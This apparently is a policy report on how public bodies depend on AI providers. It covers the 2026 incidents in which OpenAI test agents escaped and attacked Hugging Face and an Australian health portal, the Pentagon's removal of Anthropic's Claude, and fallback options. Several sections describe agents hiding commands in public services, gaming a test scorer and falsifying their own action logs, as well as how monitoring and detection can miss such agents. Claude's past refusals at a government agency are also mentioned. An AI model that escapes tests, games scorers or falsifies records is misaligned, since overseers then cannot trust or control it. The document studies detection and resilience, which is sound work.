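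The Australian case is the stronger evidence of dependence on a provider. Australia's own monitoring apparently did not reveal the intrusion first, so OpenAI both detected and attributed it. Few public bodies are as well equipped as Hugging Face, so most are likely to be closer to Australia's situation, especially if an intruder causes little disruption to the service.

Google's Gemini was also involved in intrusions during tests in May 2026, but the public had no confirmation until September, at least 93 days later. Google may have known much sooner, in which case the problem was disclosure rather than detection.

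### Looking for evidence outside the AI companies

Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026), in *Signals in the Noise*, propose looking for loss of control with open-source intelligence, which draws conclusions from public or commercially available information. Researchers already use it to follow weapons programmes and investigate human rights abuses. Based on the literature and interviews with 14 specialists, the paper lists 12 kinds of evidence that an AI system might leave behind and gives priority to three ways of finding it:

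- Collect conversations with AI systems that users have published, and look for deception or disobedience. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has documented hundreds of incidents this way.
- Search internet address and hosting records for systems that make unexpected connections or copy themselves to other machines.
- Compare what a system tells its operators with what it actually does.

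The paper came out on 23 June, 18 days before the attack on Hugging Face, and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed incident to test their methods on. The Hugging Face case is fairly discouraging for early detection. Published conversations would not have helped detect the attack, because the agents were working in internal tests with no users. Internet records might have shown odd connections, but the agents passed commands through ordinary public services, such as text-sharing sites, that rarely arouse suspicion.

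Some of the material was public at the time, including the Hugging Face dataset through which the agents exchanged commands and results. A skilled observer who found the dataset on 11 July could have warned the company up to two days before it acted. Anyone who had recognised the application that agents set up in May as the work of an AI system could have given warning about six weeks before the attack.

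Open-source methods look more useful for attribution. The specialists interviewed for the paper recommended watching for a mismatch between ability and goal, such as the skills of a state hacking team applied to something trivial. The July attack fits that description very well, because agents used several previously unknown software flaws to get information about a test. An analyst who noticed the mismatch on 16 July could have asked the few companies capable of running such a test whether any of their agents had escaped, up to four days before OpenAI found out.

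Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable place to look for AI intruders is the traffic to the data centres where advanced models run, because an agent has to contact its model for every step of its reasoning. Monitoring this traffic could expose an agent that runs on a stranger's computer and rents its model from a cloud company. It would have been less useful in July, when the agents and their models were both inside OpenAI's research systems and their traffic would have looked like that of any other test.

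Watching that traffic is also less independent than the paper suggests. The paper acknowledges that the relevant traffic is visible to cloud companies and model vendors, not to outsiders, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon supply AI models as well as computers. Yet its summary claims that none of the three priority methods needs the cooperation of leading AI labs. An investigator who avoids relying on OpenAI this way could end up relying on one of its competitors, though that is still an improvement if only OpenAI is under suspicion.

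Open-source intelligence would probably have helped Australia little, because a portal that holds health records keeps its access logs private. The government was in the best position to search those logs, but it needed to know what to look for. Bollinger and colleagues concede that open sources can't detect loss of control in real time or with high confidence. They see the method as a supplement that could reveal anomalies and help regulators justify demanding private records.

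### What mandatory reports could have shortened

In their RAND report, Somani and colleagues recommend that governments require incident reporting. How much time this saves depends on when the duty to report begins.

If companies had to report within three days of learning that their AI had entered someone else's system, the government would have heard about the Medicare case 7 to 37 days sooner. The rule would not have shortened the 44 to 74 days before OpenAI noticed. It also would have made no difference to Hugging Face, which heard from OpenAI on the day of the discovery.

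A duty to report escapes from a test environment would have applied earlier, requiring OpenAI to tell a national cyber agency about the agents' behaviour by early July at the latest. When Hugging Face reported an attack by unknown AI agents, an official with both reports could have asked OpenAI to check its records immediately. That might have brought attribution forward from 20 July to 16 July or earlier. The agency might also have asked OpenAI to keep the tests switched off after 5 July, which would have prevented the attack.

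This assumes that the agency has people who read the reports and can tell when two of them are related. If companies have to report every minor escape, important cases could get lost, much as important alerts did at OpenAI and Hugging Face. A shorter list of reporting triggers would help. It could include an agent gaining administrator control or reaching the internet from a test that was supposed to be closed.

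Reports could also help victims who haven't yet detected an intrusion. By 20 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face had identified a server and an outside account that the agents had used. If they had passed such details to cyber agencies in other countries, those agencies could have searched government logs for matches. Australia might then have found the Medicare access after about 32 days instead of 84, but only if the agents had used some of the same machines or accounts in June.

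Schneier asks why the authorities aren't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. The question is fair, but a company that expects criminal charges has a reason to interpret a reporting duty narrowly and let its lawyers delay every report. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by barring prosecutors from using the report itself as evidence, while leaving the company liable for the damage. Reporting rules would do little about a company whose leaders were using AI to seize power, because they would lie.

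### Evaluators inside the companies

An outside evaluator who works inside an AI company doesn't have to wait for a report of an intrusion. The closest example is the investigation described in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Two of the three investigators worked for METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and the third came from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI between 29 July and 16 August, but they arrived after OpenAI had identified its agents as the attackers.

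They could check a good deal about the agents because OpenAI gave them about 1,300 complete records of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. This corrected the simplest explanation, that the agents were stealing answers, which they had already worked out how to produce.

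They could say much less about the company. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out the warnings in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's own network on 19 July. The company's response was also out of scope, so the researchers did not examine why staff let the tests continue. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues say it did so sparingly and, except where they note otherwise, removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their judgements about the report.

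Even an honest company couldn't make its evidence fully reliable, because some agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions. About 7% of the records that the researchers checked contained small falsifications. An investigator who relies on a provider's logs therefore also relies, to some extent, on the agents that produced them. This makes Hugging Face's separate logs valuable, because OpenAI did not control them.

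The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI for this work and for experiments, so they were probably using OpenAI's models to investigate OpenAI's models. That was sensible when the company was cooperating, but it would be a poor choice if its leaders or its models were trying to mislead the investigators.

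A permanent evaluator could have shortened the delays more than a visiting team. Someone with access to the security alerts could have challenged the decision of 27 June, two weeks before the attack. They could also have told the Australian government about the Medicare access in August, as soon as OpenAI knew. To do this, evaluators would need to see security incidents as well as finished models, and have the right to warn victims without the company's permission. They would also need analysis tools from another supplier, because OpenAI started a set of tests on 8 July alone with tens of thousands of agents, far more than a small team could follow by reading.

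## What happened when a supplier was cut off

In 2026 the US government twice forced customers to do without Anthropic's models. In February it ordered its own agencies to stop using Claude. Civilian agencies did so within days, and the Pentagon took about seven months. In June the government issued an export directive that led Anthropic to switch off its two newest models for everyone, and customers had no time to prepare. Both cases give some idea of how long institutions need to replace a supplier, though neither was an AI emergency.

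### The dispute over surveillance and autonomous weapons

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute that followed. Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In the autumn of 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon insisted on a contract that allowed "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

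Anthropic's objections were partly technical. It didn't think Claude was reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI can do with information about Americans, and that Claude might collect more of it than the user intended. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said the company had never objected to any particular military operation. He also repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

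The Pentagon's position was that the military, not a supplier, should decide how to use its tools within the law. Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, who negotiated with Amodei, said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. If his account is accurate, this complaint is serious, because a commander who had to call a supplier in the middle of a mission would depend on that supplier. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. This complaint is weaker, because Amodei told the Pentagon, before it acted against the company, that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

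On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The second threat implied that the Pentagon needed the same model that the first treated as a danger. Hegseth also said the Pentagon had many other vendors, but according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Claude was until then the only large language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

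### Seven months to replace Claude

Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology immediately. He wrote that the government didn't need it, but gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026) notes that no American company had received one before.

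| Date in 2026 | Days since the order | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 27 February | 0 | Trump and Hegseth announce the ban |
| 3 March | 4 | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws |
| 5 March | 6 | The Pentagon gives its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |
| 26 March | 27 | A California court suspends the ban and one of the designations |
| 8 April | 40 | The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refuses to suspend the other |
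| 27 August | 181 | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | 210 | The D.C. Circuit rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 30 September | 215 | The Pentagon's final deadline |
| Early October | About 220 | The Pentagon says it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The 180 days would have ended on 1 September, about a month before the final deadline. The claim that use had ceased comes from a Pentagon spokesperson quoted by MeriTalk, and nobody outside the department appears to have checked it.

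Most of the work in replacing Claude was disconnecting it from existing systems and getting the new model approved. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March that swapping one model for another was simple. But Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, expected staff to have to disconnect Claude from each system separately. The new model would also need security approvals before it could run on a classified network, where, Kahn said, even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

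Kahn also worried about the people using it. Staff who had worked with Claude for months knew which of its answers to check twice. With a new model, they might look for Claude's usual mistakes and miss different ones. Those with the most elaborate Claude workflows would have the most to relearn. This is a good reason to practise with a second model before a crisis, when errors matter most and officers who had just switched would struggle to spot them.

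Later reports mostly matched these predictions. Models from OpenAI, xAI, Google and Nvidia replaced Claude in Maven, and Palantir had to rebuild the parts of Maven that relied on Claude. After six months, roughly a tenth of the Pentagon's classified work still ran on Claude.

Neither the Pentagon nor Palantir seems to have published what the change cost. Anthropic told the California court that the full ban could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, but the supplier's loss is a poor guide to the customer's expense. Trade associations for government contractors told the same court that the ban had thrown workflows "into disarray" and that some members would have to re-engineer their products. They were arguing against the ban, so they had a reason to stress the damage.

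Lockheed Martin, the largest American arms maker, had the opposite incentive, because it wanted to keep its largest customer. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Lockheed expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single language-model vendor. The company said this before it had replaced anything. Still, dependence on a single vendor is the right thing to look for, because a firm that already uses several models can drop one much faster.

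There is no public sign that military operations suffered, but the Pentagon didn't have to fight after suddenly losing its language model. The war with Iran began within days of the order, and the Pentagon kept using Claude Gov while it prepared the replacements. Anthropic also wanted a smooth handover, and Amodei said it was a priority that troops not lose important tools during major combat.

The Pentagon therefore took 215 days when it was allowed to be slow, and it might have moved faster under pressure. But it did not announce its eight agreements for classified networks until May, at least 63 days after the order, and a crisis would not have put those companies' models on the networks immediately. The delay is better evidence of lock-in than of dependence, because the Pentagon was replacing one model with another and nobody learned how well analysts could do the work without any.

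### Civilian agencies stopped within days

Most civilian agencies had no transition period. On the day of the order, the General Services Administration removed Claude from its USAi platform and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access. The Department of Veterans Affairs followed on 3 March, and by the end of that week the Treasury had no Anthropic models left in its systems. Homeland Security's leaders told staff to block Anthropic's tools with a firewall.

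The agencies acted before they knew what they would lose. On 2 March, three days after the order, the Department of Health and Human Services told employees to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it funded that used Anthropic's models. That instruction stopped the work, some of which may have been important.

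Even so, this is some of the best evidence that dependence in civilian offices was shallow. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California mentions no public service failing in its account of those days. Many offices could open ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot instead. One of Anthropic's commercial partners switched to a competitor's model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration. As at the Pentagon, though, this only meant switching assistants, and an order to stop using all of them would have been a much harder test.

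Some officials soon wanted Anthropic back. According to news reports that the court cites, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, the company's model for finding software flaws, in April. NASA had ended at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. Agencies could replace Claude easily because several companies sold a similar office assistant. Few if any sold an equivalent of Mythos that spring, so an agency that relied on it for cyber defence would have had more trouble replacing it. The government as a whole has since returned as a customer, and Claude is again on the OneGov price list.

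### What the two courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge each designation in a different court. The laws have similar wording, but the differences determined the outcome.

Section 3252, an older defence procurement law, defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function into, or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that this law targets hidden acts such as planting malicious code. Anthropic had stated its limits openly, and she found no reason to suspect it of planning sabotage. She also ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights by punishing it for criticising the government in public and by giving it no chance to respond first.

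Lin relied heavily on officials' behavior. Michael wrote the memo justifying the designation one business day after Hegseth announced it, although the Pentagon's rules required an assessment from its intelligence under secretary. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Officials who expected sabotage would be unlikely to negotiate to keep the product.

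Her ruling also contains the clearest public evidence on what a provider can do to a model on a classified network. Anthropic testified that once it has delivered Claude Gov, it can't alter the model, shut it down or read what users type. To update Claude, it has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and the cloud company test before approving. The government offered no evidence against this, and it dropped its earlier claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off during an operation. So Anthropic, at least, could not have cut off Claude mid-operation, though the cloud host may still have been able to stop the model.

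The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic had no such access and still ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September. It was applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion reached its conclusion in four steps:

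- An American company can be a risk, because the act refers to any person and not only to an adversary.
- Manipulating a product doesn't require a bad motive. According to Anthropic's later petition, which The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* describes, the majority took the word to mean "arrange, operate, or control".
- Training is a form of manipulation. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that Anthropic had used training to stop Claude from doing certain tasks, which the court saw as manipulating its design and operation.
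- Access after delivery is unnecessary, because Anthropic had already trained the installed model and could supply updated versions.

The court then asked only whether Hegseth's fear was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the court cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would break its terms. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that Katsas concluded the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage".

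The majority was right on the main technical point, that a model's training determines what it refuses to do and cutting its connection to the provider doesn't change that. The evidence about Claude was weaker. The refusals happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Lin also found that the two disputed limits were only contract terms, which Anthropic couldn't enforce through the software. Both courts can be right if the danger was a future version that Anthropic might train to refuse. The Pentagon's tests would probably catch open refusals in a new version, but they might miss a hidden tendency that appears only in rare situations.

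The majority's reasoning applies to any AI company, because all AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. The government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Replacing Claude with ChatGPT therefore left this risk in place and mainly changed the contract. Even the contract may have changed less than one would expect from the dispute, since O'Brien and Toropin report that OpenAI also sought protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and later had to amend its agreement.

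Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 act required the same kind of malicious intent as the older law, and that Congress had wanted to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk being called a threat to national security.

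*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, takes that worry further and asks whether a cloud company could become a supply-chain risk by saying it would suspend service over unpaid bills. The example is a little strained, because a court would still have to find the government's fear reasonable. But this court set a low bar for that, and it also excused the Pentagon's failure to warn Anthropic beforehand as harmless error.

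Under the ruling, a government with good reason to fear an AI company's leaders could exclude the company from military contracts without proving malice or giving notice. In this case, the formal designation took four days. Judges seem unlikely to slow such an exclusion in an emergency. When the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation in April, it said it didn't want to manage how the military obtained AI during a war, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Court Denies Anthropic’s Bid to Temporarily Block DOD Blacklisting*. However, excluding a supplier doesn't replace its product or stop a dangerous system running in the company's own data centres.

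Both rulings remain in force. The government can't enforce its wider ban on Anthropic, but the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and contracts. According to Mondaq, a contractor may generally still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. Steptoe noted that by 19 October the Pentagon had not posted the formal exclusion order it needs to apply the ban broadly. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

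### The sudden loss of Fable 5

The export directive of 12 June 2026 took effect much faster. Anthropic apparently disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone the same day. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) says that businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

The interruption lasted about five weeks at most for some customers. Hugging Face tried to use Fable on the attack it disclosed on 16 July, but the model's safety filter blocked the attempt, so the model must have been running again by then. Others probably regained access sooner, since Woodward and Rogoyski cite a June legal update about the Commerce Department allowing release to specific trusted partners.

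It isn't clear which foreign governments were using the two models or what they did in the meantime. The case is good evidence of how fast access can disappear, but Fable 5 was too new for it to be good evidence of what an institution loses when that happens.

The directive also differs from most risks of sharing a supplier because neither the model nor the company caused the failure. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its customers, but its home government stopped it. Checking Anthropic's finances, security and leadership would not have protected a foreign ministry. A second American supplier would have kept the ministry working in June, but a broader directive could have cut off both suppliers at once.

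### Countries without a frontier developer

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that every country except the United States and China now has this problem to some degree. The leading developers are in those two countries, which control about 90% of the computing power for developing and running the most advanced models. An ally's access therefore depends on decisions in Washington that it can't appeal. Training a leading model also costs two to three and a half times as much each year as the year before. At that rate, by the time a country had spent three years matching today's spending, the newest models would cost 8 to 43 times as much as today's.

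Europe's cyber defenders are already exposed, because several national agencies, the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO all use OpenAI's models. The June directive didn't affect those models, but a similar order to OpenAI could have cut them all off on the same day. That would be a common-cause failure with a legal rather than technical origin. The models most useful for cyber defence may also be the most likely to be restricted, since the June order was reportedly a response to the ability of Anthropic's models to find serious software flaws.

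For now, the loss would be more a handicap than a disaster. Woodward and Rogoyski call the exposure "prospective rather than immediate", because most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched software and default passwords. A government can fix those without an advanced model. Many security products also use narrower kinds of AI, which an order covering only the newest language models wouldn't affect.

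Open-weight models are the obvious substitute. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart compared one such model, Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with the best closed models.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Best closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Gaining full control through flaws in a browser engine, 41 tasks | 0 | About 20 |
| Average progress through a 32-step simulated attack on a company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
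| Completing that attack, out of 10 attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

A country that lost American models could therefore still have a useful but clearly weaker tool. These tests measured skill at attacking, which is only a rough guide to skill at defending. The testers had also turned off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models than the testers got for the results in the table.

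A country that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it, but has no guarantee of getting the next version. Beijing could stop Chinese companies from releasing their models, which would leave a government that relied on them with an old version while attackers moved on to something better. Some governments would also refuse to use a Chinese model for sensitive work, however good it is.

### Replacement times and the speed of a crisis

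A response to an AI threat might have to succeed within hours or days. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, rogue agents had spread around the world within a week. The agents that attacked Hugging Face took nearly half of their recorded actions on the first day. The Pentagon's 215 days are about 70 times as long as a three-day emergency.

| Who lost access | Warning | How soon it took effect | What they could use instead |
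|---|---|---|---|
| US civilian agencies | None | The same day to about a week | Other companies' assistants |
| The Pentagon's classified networks | Six months | About seven months | Claude, until its replacements were ready |
| Customers of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | None | Apparently the same day | Older Claude models or other companies' models |

The offices that already had another assistant could switch almost at once, but the Pentagon, which had relied on one model for its classified work, took months. Having an approved alternative already running probably mattered more than the institution's size or the importance of its work. The Pentagon would be better prepared now that Maven offers several companies' models.

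A crisis could be harder than either case in other ways. Anthropic cooperated throughout, but a company whose leaders were trying to seize power would not. Several suppliers might also become unavailable together, for example if officials had to cut power to shared data centres. Officials would then need to know what staff can do with no language model at all, which the 2026 cases don't show. The Pentagon had seven months in which it could have tested this by switching Claude off at one headquarters for a day, with no replacement, and recording what slowed down, but it has not published results from any such test.

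## Keeping the ability to act without the usual supplier

An institution can prepare for the loss of its AI assistant by keeping a second provider ready, running a fixed model on its own machines, using ordinary software without a language model, or having people do the work by hand. Options later in this list are generally slower but depend less on AI companies. The entries in this table are judgements about which losses each option would cover.

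| Fallback | One provider fails or withdraws | Washington restricts all American providers | All leading models are suspect | The office network is down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second provider | Yes | Only if it isn't American | No | No |
| Fixed model run in-house | Yes | Yes, if already downloaded | Partly | If staff can reach the machine directly |
| Ordinary software | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless AI wrote it or runs inside it | If it runs locally |
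| People working by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | If they have separate communications |

### A second provider

An office that wants to switch providers within minutes has to do most of the work beforehand. The second assistant needs security approval and access to the same files as the first. Staff must know how to use it, and somebody must have run the office's important prompts on it and compared the answers. Checking 40 such prompts each month, at 15 minutes each, would take ten hours of staff time. The software may cost little, because the OneGov deals for ChatGPT and Claude now charge only for usage.

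The Pentagon's 215-day replacement of Claude shows how long a switch can take without this preparation. The new model may also do the job worse. Toh and Mullins (2026), in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*, thought it was still unclear in late October whether the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement. Some of the news reports they cite about the difficulty of removing Claude are from March and so are weak evidence about October. But the Pentagon hasn't published a comparison that would settle the question.

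A second provider covers an outage, a closed account or a refusal specific to one company. Its model's output may also include evidence that the first model left out. A second provider is little use if all frontier models are suspect, for example because investigators don't yet know whose model a rogue agent is running on. Both providers could also fail from the same cause. Because many customers may switch at once, an office with an urgent function should try to reserve capacity in its contract with the second provider.

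### A fixed model on the institution's own machines

An institution can run an open-weight model on machines it controls, as Hugging Face did in July. The developer then can't withdraw the model, change it or read the questions users send it.

The main costs are hardware and people who can run it. A model with 700 billion weights needs about 700 gigabytes of memory if each weight is one byte, which requires a server with several high-end AI chips. If the server costs $400,000 and lasts four years, the hardware costs $100,000 a year, before electricity and staff. Ten water companies could share it for $10,000 a year each, but they would all want it at once if an attack hit the whole region.

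A suspect model is still suspect wherever it runs. Fully open models, whose developers also publish the code and training data, are easier to check, since inspecting the training data was the most effective way to detect hidden loyalties in Lamerton and Roger's tests. A model that is never updated also falls behind as attackers get newer ones, and the institution has to test each replacement before relying on it.

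Some institutions can't choose freely among open models. The US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 bans certain foreign AI products, such as those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026). The Pentagon may therefore be unable to fall back on a Chinese model the way Hugging Face did.

### Ordinary software

Databases, keyword searches, filtering rules and scripts can do parts of many jobs that institutions now give to AI assistants. They follow fixed instructions, so staff can test them in advance and expect the same result in a crisis.

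The security firm's language model reduced 6,000 daily alerts to 300 for five analysts. If the firm lost the model and its older rules let through 600 alerts, each analyst would have four minutes per alert. That is half the time they have with the model, but ten times as long as they would have with no filter. To have this fallback, the firm would have to keep the rules up to date and employ somebody who understands them.

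Fixed rules miss attacks that don't resemble earlier ones, and an attacker who knows the rules can avoid them. Fixed rules also work poorly on witness statements or incident reports written in ordinary prose, so this fallback suits detection and containment better than attribution.

An agency may also have a language model inside software it considers ordinary. The White House Office of Management and Budget's memorandum *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) exempts common commercial products with embedded AI, such as a word processor that suggests text. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that GSA's new contract clause likewise exempts products in which the language model is "incidental or ancillary". Both exemptions are reasonable for everyday purchasing, but an agency may not learn about the model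 from the contract as a result. The agency can find out by blocking the program's connection to outside AI services and seeing what stops working.

### People working by hand

The last fallback is a group of people who know the job, have the information they need on paper or on an isolated computer, and can reach each other without the office network. If a cyber agency had to warn 60 companies by telephone and each call took five minutes, the work would take one officer five hours, or five officers one hour. They would also need a recently checked, printed list of phone numbers.

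The communications have to be separate in practice. Many office telephones use the same internet connection as email, so both can fail together. An attacker might also compromise the telephone network, as some of RAND's players expected. Radios and satellite phones partly protect against this, and messengers can carry orders within a city. AI can imitate voices, so an engineer who receives an order to cut power should call back on a number from the printed list or ask for a code word agreed in person.

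This fallback covers the widest range of threats because it works even if every AI model is suspect. Its weakness is volume, since people can decide whether to disconnect one data centre but can't read millions of log entries in a day. It also costs the most, because the institution has to pay for enough staff and have them regularly practise work that an AI assistant would normally do.

### Whether people keep the skills

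The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, in the three months before and the three months after they introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. The 19 experienced doctors in the study found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of about a fifth.

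The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain part of the fall. The centres' total examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Even with the AI tool, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it in the first period, which suggests that the patients or the working conditions had changed.

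If the effect is real, it appeared within months in people who had done the job for years. It probably applies best to analysts who scan screens for rare signs of trouble, because that work resembles watching a colonoscopy. It is much less relevant to a minister deciding whether to shut down a data centre. The study also didn't test whether the doctors' detection rate would recover with practice, which an agency planning refresher training would most want to know.

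A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other information contradicts it. The evidence on officials is fairly reassuring. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) report three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last of them with civil servants. Participants did not follow an algorithm's prediction more than the same prediction from a human expert.

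That result doesn't rule out that people trust both too much. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which a government algorithm contributed to false accusations of benefit fraud, so they may have been unusually wary. The algorithm in the experiments also gave only a simple prediction, whereas a modern assistant can write a page of plausible reasons.

Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some received advice from an AI system or a human analyst. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. The participants were members of the public with no military training, and they faced no real enemy. Still, the result suggests that short introductory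 courses could leave staff confident enough to use an assistant but unable to recognise its mistakes.

For office work, much of the evidence is self-reported. *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 319 people who used AI at work and collected 936 examples of tasks. People who had more confidence in the AI reported putting less critical thought into the task. The survey can't show that AI caused this, or that anybody had become worse at thinking without it.

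A small randomised experiment provides better evidence about learning. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. In a test afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group wasn't significantly faster. Some participants who asked the assistant for explanations did well, so how people use it seems to matter.

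That experiment tested new knowledge over a single session, not the loss of old skills over years. Its result applies most directly to junior analysts and engineers, who may never acquire the skills that a manual fallback requires. An agency could have them do a job by hand before they get the assistant, so that they have a skill to maintain, and then repeat it by hand at intervals. Each round of manual work reduces output.

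### What the purchasing rules cover

Federal purchasing rules mainly help agencies move from one vendor to another. In an April 2025 memorandum, OMB told agencies to include protections against lock-in in their contracts, including transferring knowledge from the vendor, making data and models portable, giving the agency rights to code and models produced under the contract, and keeping prices and licences transparent. Contracts must let agencies test a system regularly, and any independent evaluation must use the agency's own data, which the vendor shouldn't be able to see. An agency could use the same data to check whether a second provider is good enough.

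The memorandum leaves out many of the institutions that matter most here. It doesn't apply to intelligence agencies or to AI in national security systems, which presumably include Maven. It also covers only contracts whose solicitations were issued at least 180 days after its publication, and extensions of older contracts made after that point. The first OneGov deals for AI assistants were made in August 2025, a few weeks too early to be covered.

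GSA's clause is newer and more specific. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that it came into force on 19 October 2026 and that formal rulemaking will follow. The clause lets the government suspend use of a language model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only until the vendor had fixed a performance problem, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. In a crisis, officials would not have to argue about whether they may switch the model off, but they would still need another way to do the work.

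Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) sets out the terms that matter for a fallback:

- The contractor must support the export of government data in open or standard formats and avoid restrictions that would seriously hinder a move to another service.
- It must give 30 days' written notice before adding or replacing a model.
- If a model's developer decides to retire it, the contractor has five business days after hearing of this to tell the agency.
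- When the contract ends, it must delete government data and custom developments, including specially trained model weights, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing.

The deletion rule protects confidential data, but it could also deprive an agency of a fallback. An agency that pays to train a model on its own incident reports might lose that model when it leaves the contractor. Before signing, the agency should arrange to keep a copy it can run elsewhere and check that the underlying model's licence allows this.

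The notice periods give an agency time to test its prompts on a new version, but they work only if the contractor cooperates and knows about the change far enough in advance. A hostile provider would ignore them, and Anthropic could not have given 30 days' notice of the June directive that made it disable Fable 5.

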